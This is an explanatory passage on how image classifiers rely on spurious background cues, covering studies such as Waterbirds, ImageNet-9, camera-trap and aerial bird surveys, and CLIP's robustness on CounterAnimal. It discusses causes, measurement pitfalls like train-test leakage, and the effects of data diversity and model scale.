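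The Waterbirds training set has about 24 images per species. If the original dataset contains the same mistake, about 72 of its "waterbirds" are landbirds, and around 68 of those are on water. Only 184 landbirds on water are labelled correctly, so the wrong labels would noticeably train a network to call landbirds on water waterbirds, which is the mistake Sagawa and colleagues wanted to measure. The 21% figure may therefore be somewhat too high.

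### Why training finds the background first

Developers usually train classifiers with a loss called cross-entropy. For each image it equals −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that knows only the overall proportions in Waterbirds gives every image a 76.8% probability of showing a landbird, and its average loss is 0.54. A model that also uses the background can do much better:

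- on land, the probability of a landbird is 3,498 / 3,554 = 98.4%
- on water, the probability of a waterbird is 1,057 / 1,241 = 85.2%

These probabilities reduce the average loss to 0.17, so using the background alone removes more than two thirds of the original loss. Recognising the birds would remove nearly all of it, but that is harder to learn. The birds belong to 200 species and appear in many poses, whereas forest and open water differ in colour and texture across most of the picture.

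The results after one pass through the training images fit this account. Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% at that stage, slightly below that of the background-only rule, but classified only 6.7% of the worst group correctly. If that group was waterbirds on land, the network must have recognised at least 77% of waterbirds on water to reach that average. The two groups contain the same species, so the background accounts for nearly all of the difference.

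The exceptions do little to correct the model's reliance on background. Under cross-entropy, each image pushes the model's output towards its label with a strength of 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives that label. Once the model gives a landbird a probability of 98.4% on every land background, the 3,498 landbirds there each push with a strength of only 0.016, while the 56 waterbirds on land each push the other way with a strength of 0.984. Both groups' pushes total about 55 and cancel, so the average loss creates no net push to rely less on land itself. To reduce the loss further, the model has to learn about the birds or memorise the individual exceptions.

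A large network can memorise the exceptions and also learn more about birds in general. After 300 passes through the training data, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on new waterbirds on land, the worst group, had risen from 6.7% to 60%, so the long training had taught it a lot about birds and not just about those 56 pictures. But what it had memorised about the exceptions did not carry over to new ones nearly as well as Feldman's coupling assumption requires.

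Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network in the ordinary way, to minimise average loss, but with a strong penalty on large weights, which limits memorisation. It classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, although its average test accuracy was 95.7%. Limiting memorisation therefore doesn't remove the shortcut as long as using it lowers the average loss.

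### When larger networks make it worse

If memorising exceptions is part of the problem, a larger network might be worse, since it can memorise more. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that overparameterisation can increase the error on rare groups even as it reduces the average error. Overparameterisation here means making a model much larger than it needs to be to fit every training image.

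The effect appeared when training gave the rare groups extra weight. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was poor at every size.

One explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. Suppose the bird's appearance alone gave the wrong answer for 10% of the training images, because of blur or awkward poses. A model that relied on the bird would have to memorise about 480 images, while one that relied on the background would have to memorise only the 240 whose background doesn't match the type of bird. A large model can memorise those 240 and so fit the whole training set while still relying on the background.

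A small model can't do that. If the four groups count equally in training, the background-only rule is right only half the time, so a small model has to use the bird to get a low loss.

This also explains why the proportions matter. If only 80% of the birds were on matching backgrounds, a model relying on the background would have 959 exceptions to memorise, more than if it relied on the bird. Relying on the bird also takes less memorising if developers discard images until every group has 56. A rule based only on the background then fails on 112 of the remaining 224 images, while a rule based on the bird fails on about 22. In the 2020 experiments, larger models did better on the worst group after this kind of balancing, even though they had far less data.

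Pham and colleagues later qualified the result. They trained image and language networks of many sizes in the ordinary way, without giving rare groups extra weight, and found that larger networks did no worse on the group with the highest error. On Waterbirds, larger networks did better if they had already been trained on other images. Going from 18 layers to 152 reduced their worst-group error by about 18%. For networks trained from scratch, size made little difference.

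The two papers don't contradict each other, because the harm in the first came from combining a large model with reweighting. Pham and colleagues advise using a larger pretrained model when a developer doesn't know which groups are rare and so can't reweight them.

### How much backgrounds reveal in ordinary photographs

Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure, so Waterbirds cannot show how strongly backgrounds correlate with labels in ordinary photographs. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured this with ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, including birds, dogs, fish and vehicles.

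Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, classified around 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of that score may come from the size of the gap where the object had been. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on background-only images, apparently by using the size of the gap.

Xiao and colleagues then pasted the objects onto different backgrounds. One test set used backgrounds from other images of the object's own class, and a second used backgrounds from random classes. Both sets have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy mostly reflects the background. One network scored 89.9% on the first set and 75.6% on the second. The gap was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

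Xiao and colleagues varied the size of the training set from a quarter of the basic ImageNet-9 set to four times its size. More data of the same kind raised accuracy on all the test sets, but the gap stayed almost the same. Networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps, and the researchers could not explain why, since neither the number of images nor the use of finer classes accounted for much of the difference. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be less affected by misleading backgrounds, although they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone.

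The network classified about 35% of the images correctly with their original background but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that changed the network's answer to the background's class. A single insect background did this to 52% of the objects that were not insects. Because the search selected for misleading backgrounds, its results show how strongly a background can override an object but don't measure how often this happens in use.

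Misleading backgrounds also affect newer models. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, on Waterbirds without training them on it, and all of them did worse when the background was misleading. *SpurLens* warns that such models may also make mistakes because the pasted images look unnatural. That could lower accuracy on all four groups, but it less obviously explains a difference between them. Test sets of unedited photographs, such as CounterAnimal, avoid this problem. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a prompt that asks Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, to name the type of bird and ignore the background.

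### When the background is good evidence

Using the background can be sensible, and people do it too. A birdwatcher who sees a dark blur far out on a lake will guess that it is a duck, and will usually be right. Xiao and colleagues note that human vision also uses backgrounds, particularly when objects are blurred or distorted. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, a trade-off between reducing reliance on such a feature and reducing error on new data from the same distribution, so some reliance can improve accuracy.

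The Waterbirds counts show how much weight a classifier should give the background. The dataset has 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the odds that a bird on water is a landbird are about 0.17 to 1. Suppose the bird is blurred, and what can be seen of its shape is twice as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird, whatever the background. Doubling the odds gives about 0.35 to 1, so "waterbird" is the better answer and will be right about 74% of the time. If the picture is clear and the shape is 100 times as likely for a landbird, the odds become about 17 to 1 and the answer should be "landbird".

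A model that still labels the clear picture "waterbird" is giving the background more weight than its own training data justifies. This probably accounts for much of the 21% and 40%. Using group DRO, a training method that targets the group with the highest loss, Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 91.4% of the images in every group correctly, so most of the birds were recognisable on either background.

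The model can get the blurred bird wrong when the proportions change. Suppose a flood puts half of all landbirds on water, while the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds stays the same. The odds that a bird on water is a landbird rise from 0.17 to about 1.7, and the same blurred shape raises them to 3.5. The best label is now "landbird", but a model that learned the old proportions will still label the bird "waterbird", because it uses the background in a way that was reasonable in training.

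Even if birds appear against each background in the same proportions as in the training data, relying on the background can defeat the model's purpose. For example, an ecologist may want to know whether thrushes have begun to feed on flooded fields. A model that treats water as evidence against a thrush will tend to misidentify the thrushes on those fields, even if its average accuracy is high.

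## Bird and animal models in new places

Waterbirds consists of composite images, so it cannot show how a model performs on real birds at a site it was not trained on. Aerial surveys and camera traps provide better evidence because ecologists keep adding new sites and often have experts label the photographs.

### Ducks off Cape Cod and on Lake Michigan

In *Challenges and solutions for automated avian recognition in aerial imagery*, Miao, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on aerial photographs of waterbirds off Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and tested it there and on Lake Michigan. Experts had cut out and labelled each bird by hand, 10,682 from Cape Cod and 236 from the lake, so the network only had to classify birds that people had already found. Both surveys covered open water, so the presence of water could not distinguish one species from another the way it distinguishes the two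 classes in Waterbirds.

The training images included 6,246 common eiders but only 17 long-tailed ducks. The network recognised 99.0% of the eiders in the Cape Cod test set and none of the five long-tailed ducks. On Lake Michigan it recognised none of 231. Miao and colleagues then changed the training in two stages:

| Training | Long-tailed ducks recognised, Cape Cod | Long-tailed ducks recognised, Lake Michigan |
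|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 5 | 0 of 231 |
| Rebalanced | 5 of 5 | 116 of 231 (50.2%) |
| Rebalanced, then adapted to the lake | not reported | 187 of 231 (80.9%) |

The rebalanced version used a loss function that requires a wider margin between a rare species and the others and gives rare species more weight late in training. The researchers also changed how they used 466 images of scoters (another sea duck) that experts couldn't identify to species. These images had been a separate class, and now served as uncertain examples of two scoter species. Rebalancing alone had already raised the Cape Cod result to five out of five, so it probably accounts for most of the gain.

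It also lowered accuracy on eiders to 91.9%, so the model misidentified about 225 more of them. The average of the six class accuracies rose from 41.9% to 75.8%, but accuracy across all Cape Cod test images fell from about 95% to 89%.

These results help separate the effect of scarce training images from the effect of the new site on Lake Michigan. The standard network also failed on long-tailed ducks at Cape Cod, so its score of 0 out of 231 on the lake may be due entirely to the shortage of training images. After rebalancing dealt with the shortage, the network recognised all five Cape Cod ducks but still missed half of those on the lake. A network that is right half the time would recognise all five only about 3% of the time, so the new site probably did make the task harder. Five birds are too few to show how much harder.

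Miao and colleagues point to image resolution, since long-tailed ducks from one site appear three to four times as large as those from the other, but they contradict themselves about which site has the larger images. They also did not isolate the effect of resolution by testing the network on resized images, and light, water and cameras may have differed between the sites too.

The last stage used FixMatch, a method that needs no labels from the new site. The model labels a slightly altered copy of a Lake Michigan image, then learns to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. Accuracy rose to 80.9%, but it was measured on the same images the model had adapted to, so accuracy on new images from the lake could be lower. Of the 236 images, 231 showed long-tailed ducks, so a model that drifted towards that answer would score well. The model got four of the other five images right, but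 five are too few to rule out that drift.

### The same species at a new camera

Camera traps allow a cleaner test of the effect of place. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, where the same animals occur throughout. They trained a classifier on 13,553 images from ten cameras, then tested it on images from the same cameras on other days and on images from nine new cameras. They trained and tested on both whole photographs and crops made from hand-drawn boxes around the animals.

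| Input | Error at training cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled in both cases. The two test sets had a similar mix of species, so a change in species frequency probably does not explain the increase.

More photographs from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new ones. With a quarter, half and all of the training images per camera, accuracy on crops from new cameras was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Going from two training cameras to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. They also estimated that a species needs 10,000 training images to have the same error rate at new cameras as it has with 500 at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because the fitted lines behind it explain only about a quarter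 of the variation between species.

The iWildCam competitions made this problem a regular benchmark. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes the first competition, which tested models on new camera locations. A year later, the organisers made the task harder by testing models in a new region, with some species that were absent from the training data. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) concludes that the best methods of the time could not handle this.

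### When test photographs leak into training

A developer can miss this problem by dividing the photographs poorly between training and testing. In *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset*, Liu and Burghardt (2025) used 3.7 million North American camera-trap images of 48 species and subspecies. More than half of the images showed domestic cows. The researchers capped each class at 100,000 images and randomly split the remaining 816,495 into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

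A random split can put frames from the same burst in both the training and test sets. If 80% of images go to training and one frame of a three-frame burst lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. This leakage between training and test data means the model can score well by matching a photograph to one taken a second earlier, with the same animal in front of the same bush.

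Liu and Burghardt's best model scored 99.40% on the random split, and 99.22% on the less common species. They knew the bursts made this test too easy, so they built a second one from a separate collection, with nine of the less common species and no overlap in place or time. On this test, the same model scored 52.55%. It recognised 88% of the coyotes but none of the 427 wild turkeys or 63 horses.

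Not all of this drop comes from leakage, because the new photographs also differ in place, lighting and the animals' poses. Holding out whole cameras from the original collection would help show how much each factor contributed.

Leakage also makes it hard to choose between models. Models trained with four different loss functions scored between 99.31% and 99.40% on the random split, but between 48.3% and 52.6% on the separate collection. An earlier change of optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) looked like progress on the random split, where it raised the score from 95.5% to 96.8%, but it lowered the score on the separate collection from 39.5% to 38.3%.

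### Finding the animal, then cropping it

Many camera-trap systems now use the two-stage pipeline that Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, which combines a general animal detector with a classifier. The detector is already trained, so ecologists need only a smaller set of labelled images to train a classifier for a new region. Survey teams use a similar pipeline over the sea. USGS's *Deep Learning for Automated Detection and Classification of Waterfowl* describes a two-stage system for aerial surveys, with more than 70,000 labelled animals in about 205 categories.

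Cropping helps partly because it preserves detail. Suppose a thrush is 100 pixels long in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide. The classifier in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* takes images 299 pixels wide, so shrinking the whole photograph to fit would leave the thrush about 15 pixels long. A crop can keep all 100 pixels. Cropping also removes most of the scenery, so the classifier is less likely to learn to treat a particular fallen log as a sign of a raccoon.

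The pipeline also uses the fact that finding an animal transfers to new places better than naming it does. In the same 2018 experiments, the detectors' mean average precision, a score lowered by both misses and false alarms, fell only from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones.

A crop still contains background. DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier for African wildlife, uses square crops with padding equal to 20% of the longer side of the animal's box. If a bird floating on a pond has a box of 100 by 60 pixels, the square is at least 120 pixels wide, so the box fills at most 42% of the crop and more than half of the crop is water.

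Cropping also doesn't change the light, the bird's pose or the number of training images. The long-tailed ducks on Lake Michigan were already neatly cropped, and the standard network missed all of them. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, say that small animals remain difficult to classify. Cropping can also remove useful evidence. *Paying Attention to Other Animal Detections Improves Camera Trap Classification Models* points out that most pipelines classify each crop separately and ignore nearby animals and neighbouring frames, which people often use. For example, a blurred bird is easier to name if you can see that it is in a flock of starlings.

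### Recent models at unseen African sites

A test from November 2026 shows how much the choice of pipeline can matter. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus compared four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA pairs MegaDetector with a classifier trained on 52,292 images from the region, and SpeciesNet has the same two-stage design but covers the whole world. YOLOv10x and YOLO26x are single-stage detectors trained on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA.

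| Model | Correct species | Found an animal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 53.0% | 97.7% |
| YOLOv10x | 55.6% | 76.6% |
| YOLO26x | 54.7% | 75.5% |

The single-stage detectors failed mainly by finding no animal in about a quarter of the images. SpeciesNet found nearly all the animals at these sites but named a species in only 57% of the images. Those names were right 93.6% of the time, about the same as in the test that Birch and Morris report, where SpeciesNet named a species far more often.

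In another 31.7% of images it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Counting these as correct would raise its score to about 85%. Broader labels might be good enough for a first sort of survey photographs, but a ranger who has asked for alerts about buffalo would not get one for an image labeled "bovidae family".

SpeciesNet did worst in the Malawian woodland, where it named the correct species in 34% of images. The helmeted guineafowl, a common bird, was one of the hardest species for the model, which recognised it at most 22% of the time.

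Fergus's group released the winning model and both single-stage detectors, and the test favors the winner by counting only exact species names as correct. However, Fergus did not check whether SpeciesNet had trained on any of the test images, and any overlap would have helped SpeciesNet.

Fergus attributes the gap between DeepFaune-SSA and the single-stage detectors to the two-stage design, because all three were trained on the same regional images. But MegaDetector had also been trained on millions of images from many other projects, and this more varied training data probably explains part of the gap.

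### A general bird detector, and what 1,000 local birds add

Aerial surveys have a counterpart to MegaDetector that finds birds without naming the species. Weinstein, Garner and colleagues (2022), in *A general deep learning model for bird detection in high-resolution airborne imagery*, built it from more than 250,000 labelled birds in 13 projects around the world. To test it on new places, they left out one large dataset at a time, trained on the others and measured recall and precision on the one left out. Recall is the share of birds the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are birds.

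| Training | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No local birds | over 65% | over 50% |
| About 1,000 local birds added | 84% | 69% |

Results vary widely between the sites in these averages. In an earlier version of the paper, Weinstein, Garner and colleagues (2021) report that precision on Canadian marsh birds was 18.9% without local training, so about four in five detections were false alarms. For sea ducks on the Atlantic, with nothing but water behind them, training on 1,000 local birds raised recall from 27% to 98%.

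Weinstein and colleagues looked at the images and found that local training often stopped the detector from mistaking shadows, rocks and leaves for birds. It also taught the detector how large the birds should appear. Size is the more likely explanation for the sea ducks, because the detector's main error there was missing ducks, and the open water had no rocks or leaves to mistake for birds.

Starting from the general detector was also more reliable than training on local birds alone. It gave better results at every site with fewer than 5,000 local birds. A detector trained only on 20,000 West African terns found none of the terns in the test images after 70 passes through the training data but 84% after 110, so an ecologist could easily have stopped training too early.

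In *Automated Detection of Salvin's Albatrosses*, Rogers, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tried the detector on drone images of eight islets off New Zealand. People had marked 66,635 albatrosses on 571 image tiles, or about 117 per tile. At that density, 1,000 local birds may come from only nine tiles, so labelling them takes little time but may cover few backgrounds.

Without new training, the detector's average F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.50. Cutting each tile into smaller overlapping pieces, instead of resizing it whole, raised the score to 0.66. Because the birds and the detector stayed the same, this is direct evidence that image scale can matter a great deal. The Lake Michigan test had left that uncertain.

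Rogers and colleagues then trained the detector on seven islets at a time and tested it on the eighth. This raised the average score to 0.70, and stronger variation in the colour, brightness and size of the training images raised it to 0.75. The detector still missed about 19% of the albatrosses, and 29% of its detections were false. It mistook penguins for albatrosses, and on islets with strong shadows it often mistook the terrain for birds. On one islet, ordinary training on the other seven lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.64, even though all eight are granite islets in one small group with the same species of albatross.

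### When local training makes a model worse

Two studies from 2026 examined training on local camera-trap images. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, asked whether first training a network on animals in the Serengeti, in Tanzania, helps it classify animals in Kenya. They trained networks on Serengeti images, then on Kenyan ones, and tested them on Kenyan images that an expert had labelled.

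For networks already trained on ImageNet, adding a Serengeti stage shortened the Kenyan training but did not improve accuracy. Starting from ImageNet alone also worked better than starting from the Serengeti images alone, although the Serengeti images look much more like the Kenyan ones. This may be because the balanced Serengeti set had only about 11,200 images, while ImageNet has more than a million. Including images on which volunteers disagreed improved accuracy within each dataset, but using them in the Serengeti stage brought no consistent benefit in Kenya. All the networks had some Kenyan training, so the study does not show how well a Serengeti model would perform in Kenya without it.

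Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras for at least six months each. They first tested BioCLIP 2 without local training, giving it a list of the species to expect at each camera. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. How to predict whether the model will be accurate at a new camera is still an open question.

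They then trained the model on all the labelled images from a camera so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. At 20 cameras for which they give detailed results, this ordinary training lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2% and made the model worse at every one. Some species had few or no training images because they had rarely walked past. The vegetation and the mix of animals also changed between periods, so distribution shift can occur from season to season even at a fixed camera.

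Jeon and colleagues got better results by adjusting only a small part of the model and using a loss function designed for imbalanced classes, which raised the average to 82.2%. This version still did worse than the original BioCLIP 2 at five of the 20 cameras, and the original had already scored above 84% at four of those five. It therefore makes sense for ecologists to label some recent images from a camera and test the original model on them before deciding whether to retrain it.

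## What larger datasets and models have changed

BioCLIP 2 did very well at many of the cameras that Jeon and colleagues followed, even without local training. The size of its training set probably explains much of this, but a larger dataset can help in several ways. It may contain more photographs of the same kinds, more kinds of photograph, or better labels, and developers often train a larger network on it. The distinction matters for the thrush on the pond, because another ten million photographs of thrushes on lawns would add few or none of thrushes on water.

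### Accuracy on the line

The simplest argument for scale is that models that do better on familiar images usually do better on unfamiliar ones too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) scored more than 3,000 models on test images from the same source as their training images, and again on images from a different source. When they plotted the second score against the first, the points usually lay close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected in nearly the same way, the line explained 99.6% of the variation.

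The axes of these plots use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This scale stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% spans more of the axis than one from 50% to 51%.

The fit was looser for images from camera traps at new locations. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, which explained 88% of the variation among them, and networks trained from scratch followed another, which explained 54%.

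Miller and colleagues also trained models on random samples of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using between 1% and 80% of the training images. Models trained on more images scored higher on both familiar and unfamiliar images but stayed on the same line. More data of the same kind therefore improved the unfamiliar score only as much as any other change that raised the familiar score by the same amount.

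Suppose that models trained on one set of cameras follow the line

Φ⁻¹(accuracy at new cameras) = Φ⁻¹(accuracy at familiar cameras) − 0.5

A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy at new cameras minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) uses the same kind of formula to compare photographs with and without a misleading feature. Three invented models show how it works:

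| Training data | Familiar cameras | New cameras, predicted | New cameras, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample from the familiar cameras | 80% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0 |
| Large sample from the familiar cameras | 95% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 0 |
| Images from many other places | 90% | 78.3% | 85.0% | 6.7 points |

The second model is the best choice of the three for an ecologist because it is the most accurate at new cameras, even though it has no effective robustness. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out why a model does well. The third model must have gained something from its data that more images from the familiar cameras would not have supplied.

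Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. Models that were all about 95% accurate on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

The link between higher familiar scores and better performance on shifted images can also hold for a whole test set but fail for part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for such parts. In several widely used test sets, it found subsets, sometimes more than half of the images, on which models with higher familiar scores did worse. Because the method looks for these subsets, its results don't show how likely any particular group is to behave this way. But a rare group could easily do so unnoticed,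 because it has so little weight in the average.

### How CLIP rose above the line

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned images from the web. The paper compared the largest version of CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet's ordinary photographs, but on sketches of the same classes, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ResNet scored 25.2%.

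Near-copies of the test images in CLIP's training data explain little of its gain. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that closely resembled the test sets. Accuracy fell by 11% of its earlier value on the sketches and by less on the other test sets. The remaining training images could still include many other sketches.

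In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the mix of training images, the use of captions in training, the use of text in testing, and the loss function. They found that the more diverse mix of images was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing. This is the best reason to credit CLIP's robustness to diversity rather than size, although very diverse datasets are nearly always large.

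*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found that diversity helped when CLIP models were trained on chosen mixtures of image styles. Training on clip art and paintings helped the models recognise sketches, while infographics and quick drawings had little effect or slightly lowered the score. Models did worse on a style if they had trained on some classes in that style than if they had never seen the style. Similarly, a collection with many ducks on water but no thrushes on water might be worse for recognising a floating thrush than one with no water, because the model would learn that birds on water are ducks.

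CLIP's results on camera-trap images are mixed. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) reports results for six versions of CLIP on one camera-trap dataset. The best reached 83.2%, ahead of every model pretrained on ImageNet, but another scored only 70.6%, less than two other versions that had done worse on ImageNet. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that on Waterbirds, CLIP correctly classified 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water.

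Further training on narrower data can also reduce this robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly after researchers fitted a new final layer on ImageNet, even though the rest of the network stayed the same. This may partly explain why ordinary local training made BioCLIP 2 worse at some cameras.

### How often a concept has to appear

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often concepts appear in the training data of 34 models and how well the models recognise them. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal gain in accuracy needed several times as many examples as the last. For instance, if a model's accuracy on a species rises from 40% with 100 training images to 50% with 1,000, it would need 10,000 images to reach 60% and 100,000 to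 reach 70%. The signal-to-noise argument also predicts slow progress on rare cases, but this pattern comes from measurements on real models.

A logarithmic trend also suggests why a larger dataset might not narrow the gap between common and rare concepts. If accuracy is a + b log₁₀ f, where f is the number of training images that show the concept, then making the dataset ten times larger with the same mix raises accuracy by b points for every concept. A species that starts with 100,000 images stays 3b points ahead of one that starts with 100, until the common species gets close to 100% accuracy and can't improve much further. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern. More images of the same kind raised accuracy everywhere but left the gap between backgrounds nearly unchanged.

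These frequencies are for single concepts. A model may need far fewer images of a combination such as a thrush on a pond, if what Wiedemer and colleagues found for pairs of objects also holds for an object and its background.

### Real animals on uncommon backgrounds

CounterAnimal tests this more directly, with unedited photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, downloaded between 300 and 800 recent photographs per animal class from iNaturalist. They removed poor or ambiguous pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured the accuracy of one small CLIP model on each class against different backgrounds. If accuracy varied by more than five percentage points, they kept the photographs on the easiest and hardest backgrounds. This left 45 classes with 7,174 photographs on easy backgrounds and 5,926 on hard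 ones.

The model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The small CLIP model used to build the test recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

The drop was smaller for other models and depended heavily on the network and its training data. In the table, LAION400M and LAION2B are web collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned images. DataComp1B is a more strictly filtered collection of about 1 billion.

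| Network | Training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ViT-B/16) | LAION400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Base (ViT-B/16) | LAION2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Base (ViT-B/16) | DataComp1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | DataComp1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
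| Largest (ViT-bigG/14) | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Training on five times as many images of much the same kind reduced the drop by only about one or two points. Switching from LAION2B to DataComp1B, which has about half as many images, reduced it by four points for the base network and nearly seven for the large one. Larger networks also did better. Among those trained on LAION2B, the drop was 20.0 points for the base network and 10.6 for the largest. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing members of a class from images that only share a misleading feature with it.

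Part of this improvement is automatic, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room for a drop. On the probit scale, which adjusts for this, the large network's gap between backgrounds is 0.53 with LAION400M, 0.50 with LAION2B and 0.40 with DataComp1B. Better data therefore narrowed the gap by more than higher accuracy alone would explain, while more data made only a small difference.

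The ostriches come close to the thrush on the pond. Wang and colleagues looked at the 100 images in LAION-5B, an even larger web collection, that best matched the word "ostrich". They counted 30 with the bird on the ground and none with it in water. Yet models differed widely on ostriches in water:

| Network | Training data | Ostriches on the ground | Ostriches in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/32) | LAION400M | 79.6% | 57.5% |
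| Base (ViT-B/16) | LAION400M | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION400M | 93.2% | 91.2% |

The large network was trained on the same images as the small one but lost almost no accuracy on ostriches in water, so a shortage of such pictures doesn't make failure inevitable. However, ostriches are easier to recognise than most birds, and the small network's drop is probably exaggerated because Wang and colleagues used that network to choose the backgrounds.

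### How the choice of test affects the result

ImageNet models did better than many CLIP models on CounterAnimal. The accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet fell by only 10.0 points, half as much as that of the same network trained as a CLIP model on LAION2B. This is largely because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the test's backgrounds, so the result contradicts CLIP's success with sketches less than it seems to. When they repeated the process with an ImageNet model choosing the backgrounds, accuracy fell by 18.4 points for the ImageNet ViT-B/16 and 16.5 for the CLIP version.

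Each kind of model does relatively badly on backgrounds chosen to mislead it. Neither test measures how often such backgrounds occur in practice, so neither can show which model would make fewer mistakes on a bird survey.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether backgrounds cause the drop at all. They divided each image into regions, hid one region at a time from a CLIP model's attention, and measured how much this weakened the image's match to the predicted label. If the important regions lay mostly outside the animal, they counted the mistake as background-driven. By this measure, the background caused 6.2% of the errors on CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. Background-driven errors therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error between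 the groups.

Most of the mistakes were between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. The two sets of photographs also differ in more than background. For example, flamingos in the sky are flying, while those on water are usually standing. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses a method that separates an object from its background. With or without the method, the gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at around 10% for one strong CLIP model and 6% for another, which suggests that most of the gap comes from something other than the background.

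But the region measure may miss some of the background's influence. A model could look mainly at a jaguar's spots and still label it a cheetah because of the grass behind it. Agarwal and colleagues would attribute that mistake to the animal.

In a second experiment, the researchers found a much larger effect. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put every object on 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. A CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. It barely fell for some classes, but dropped by more than 50 points for three.

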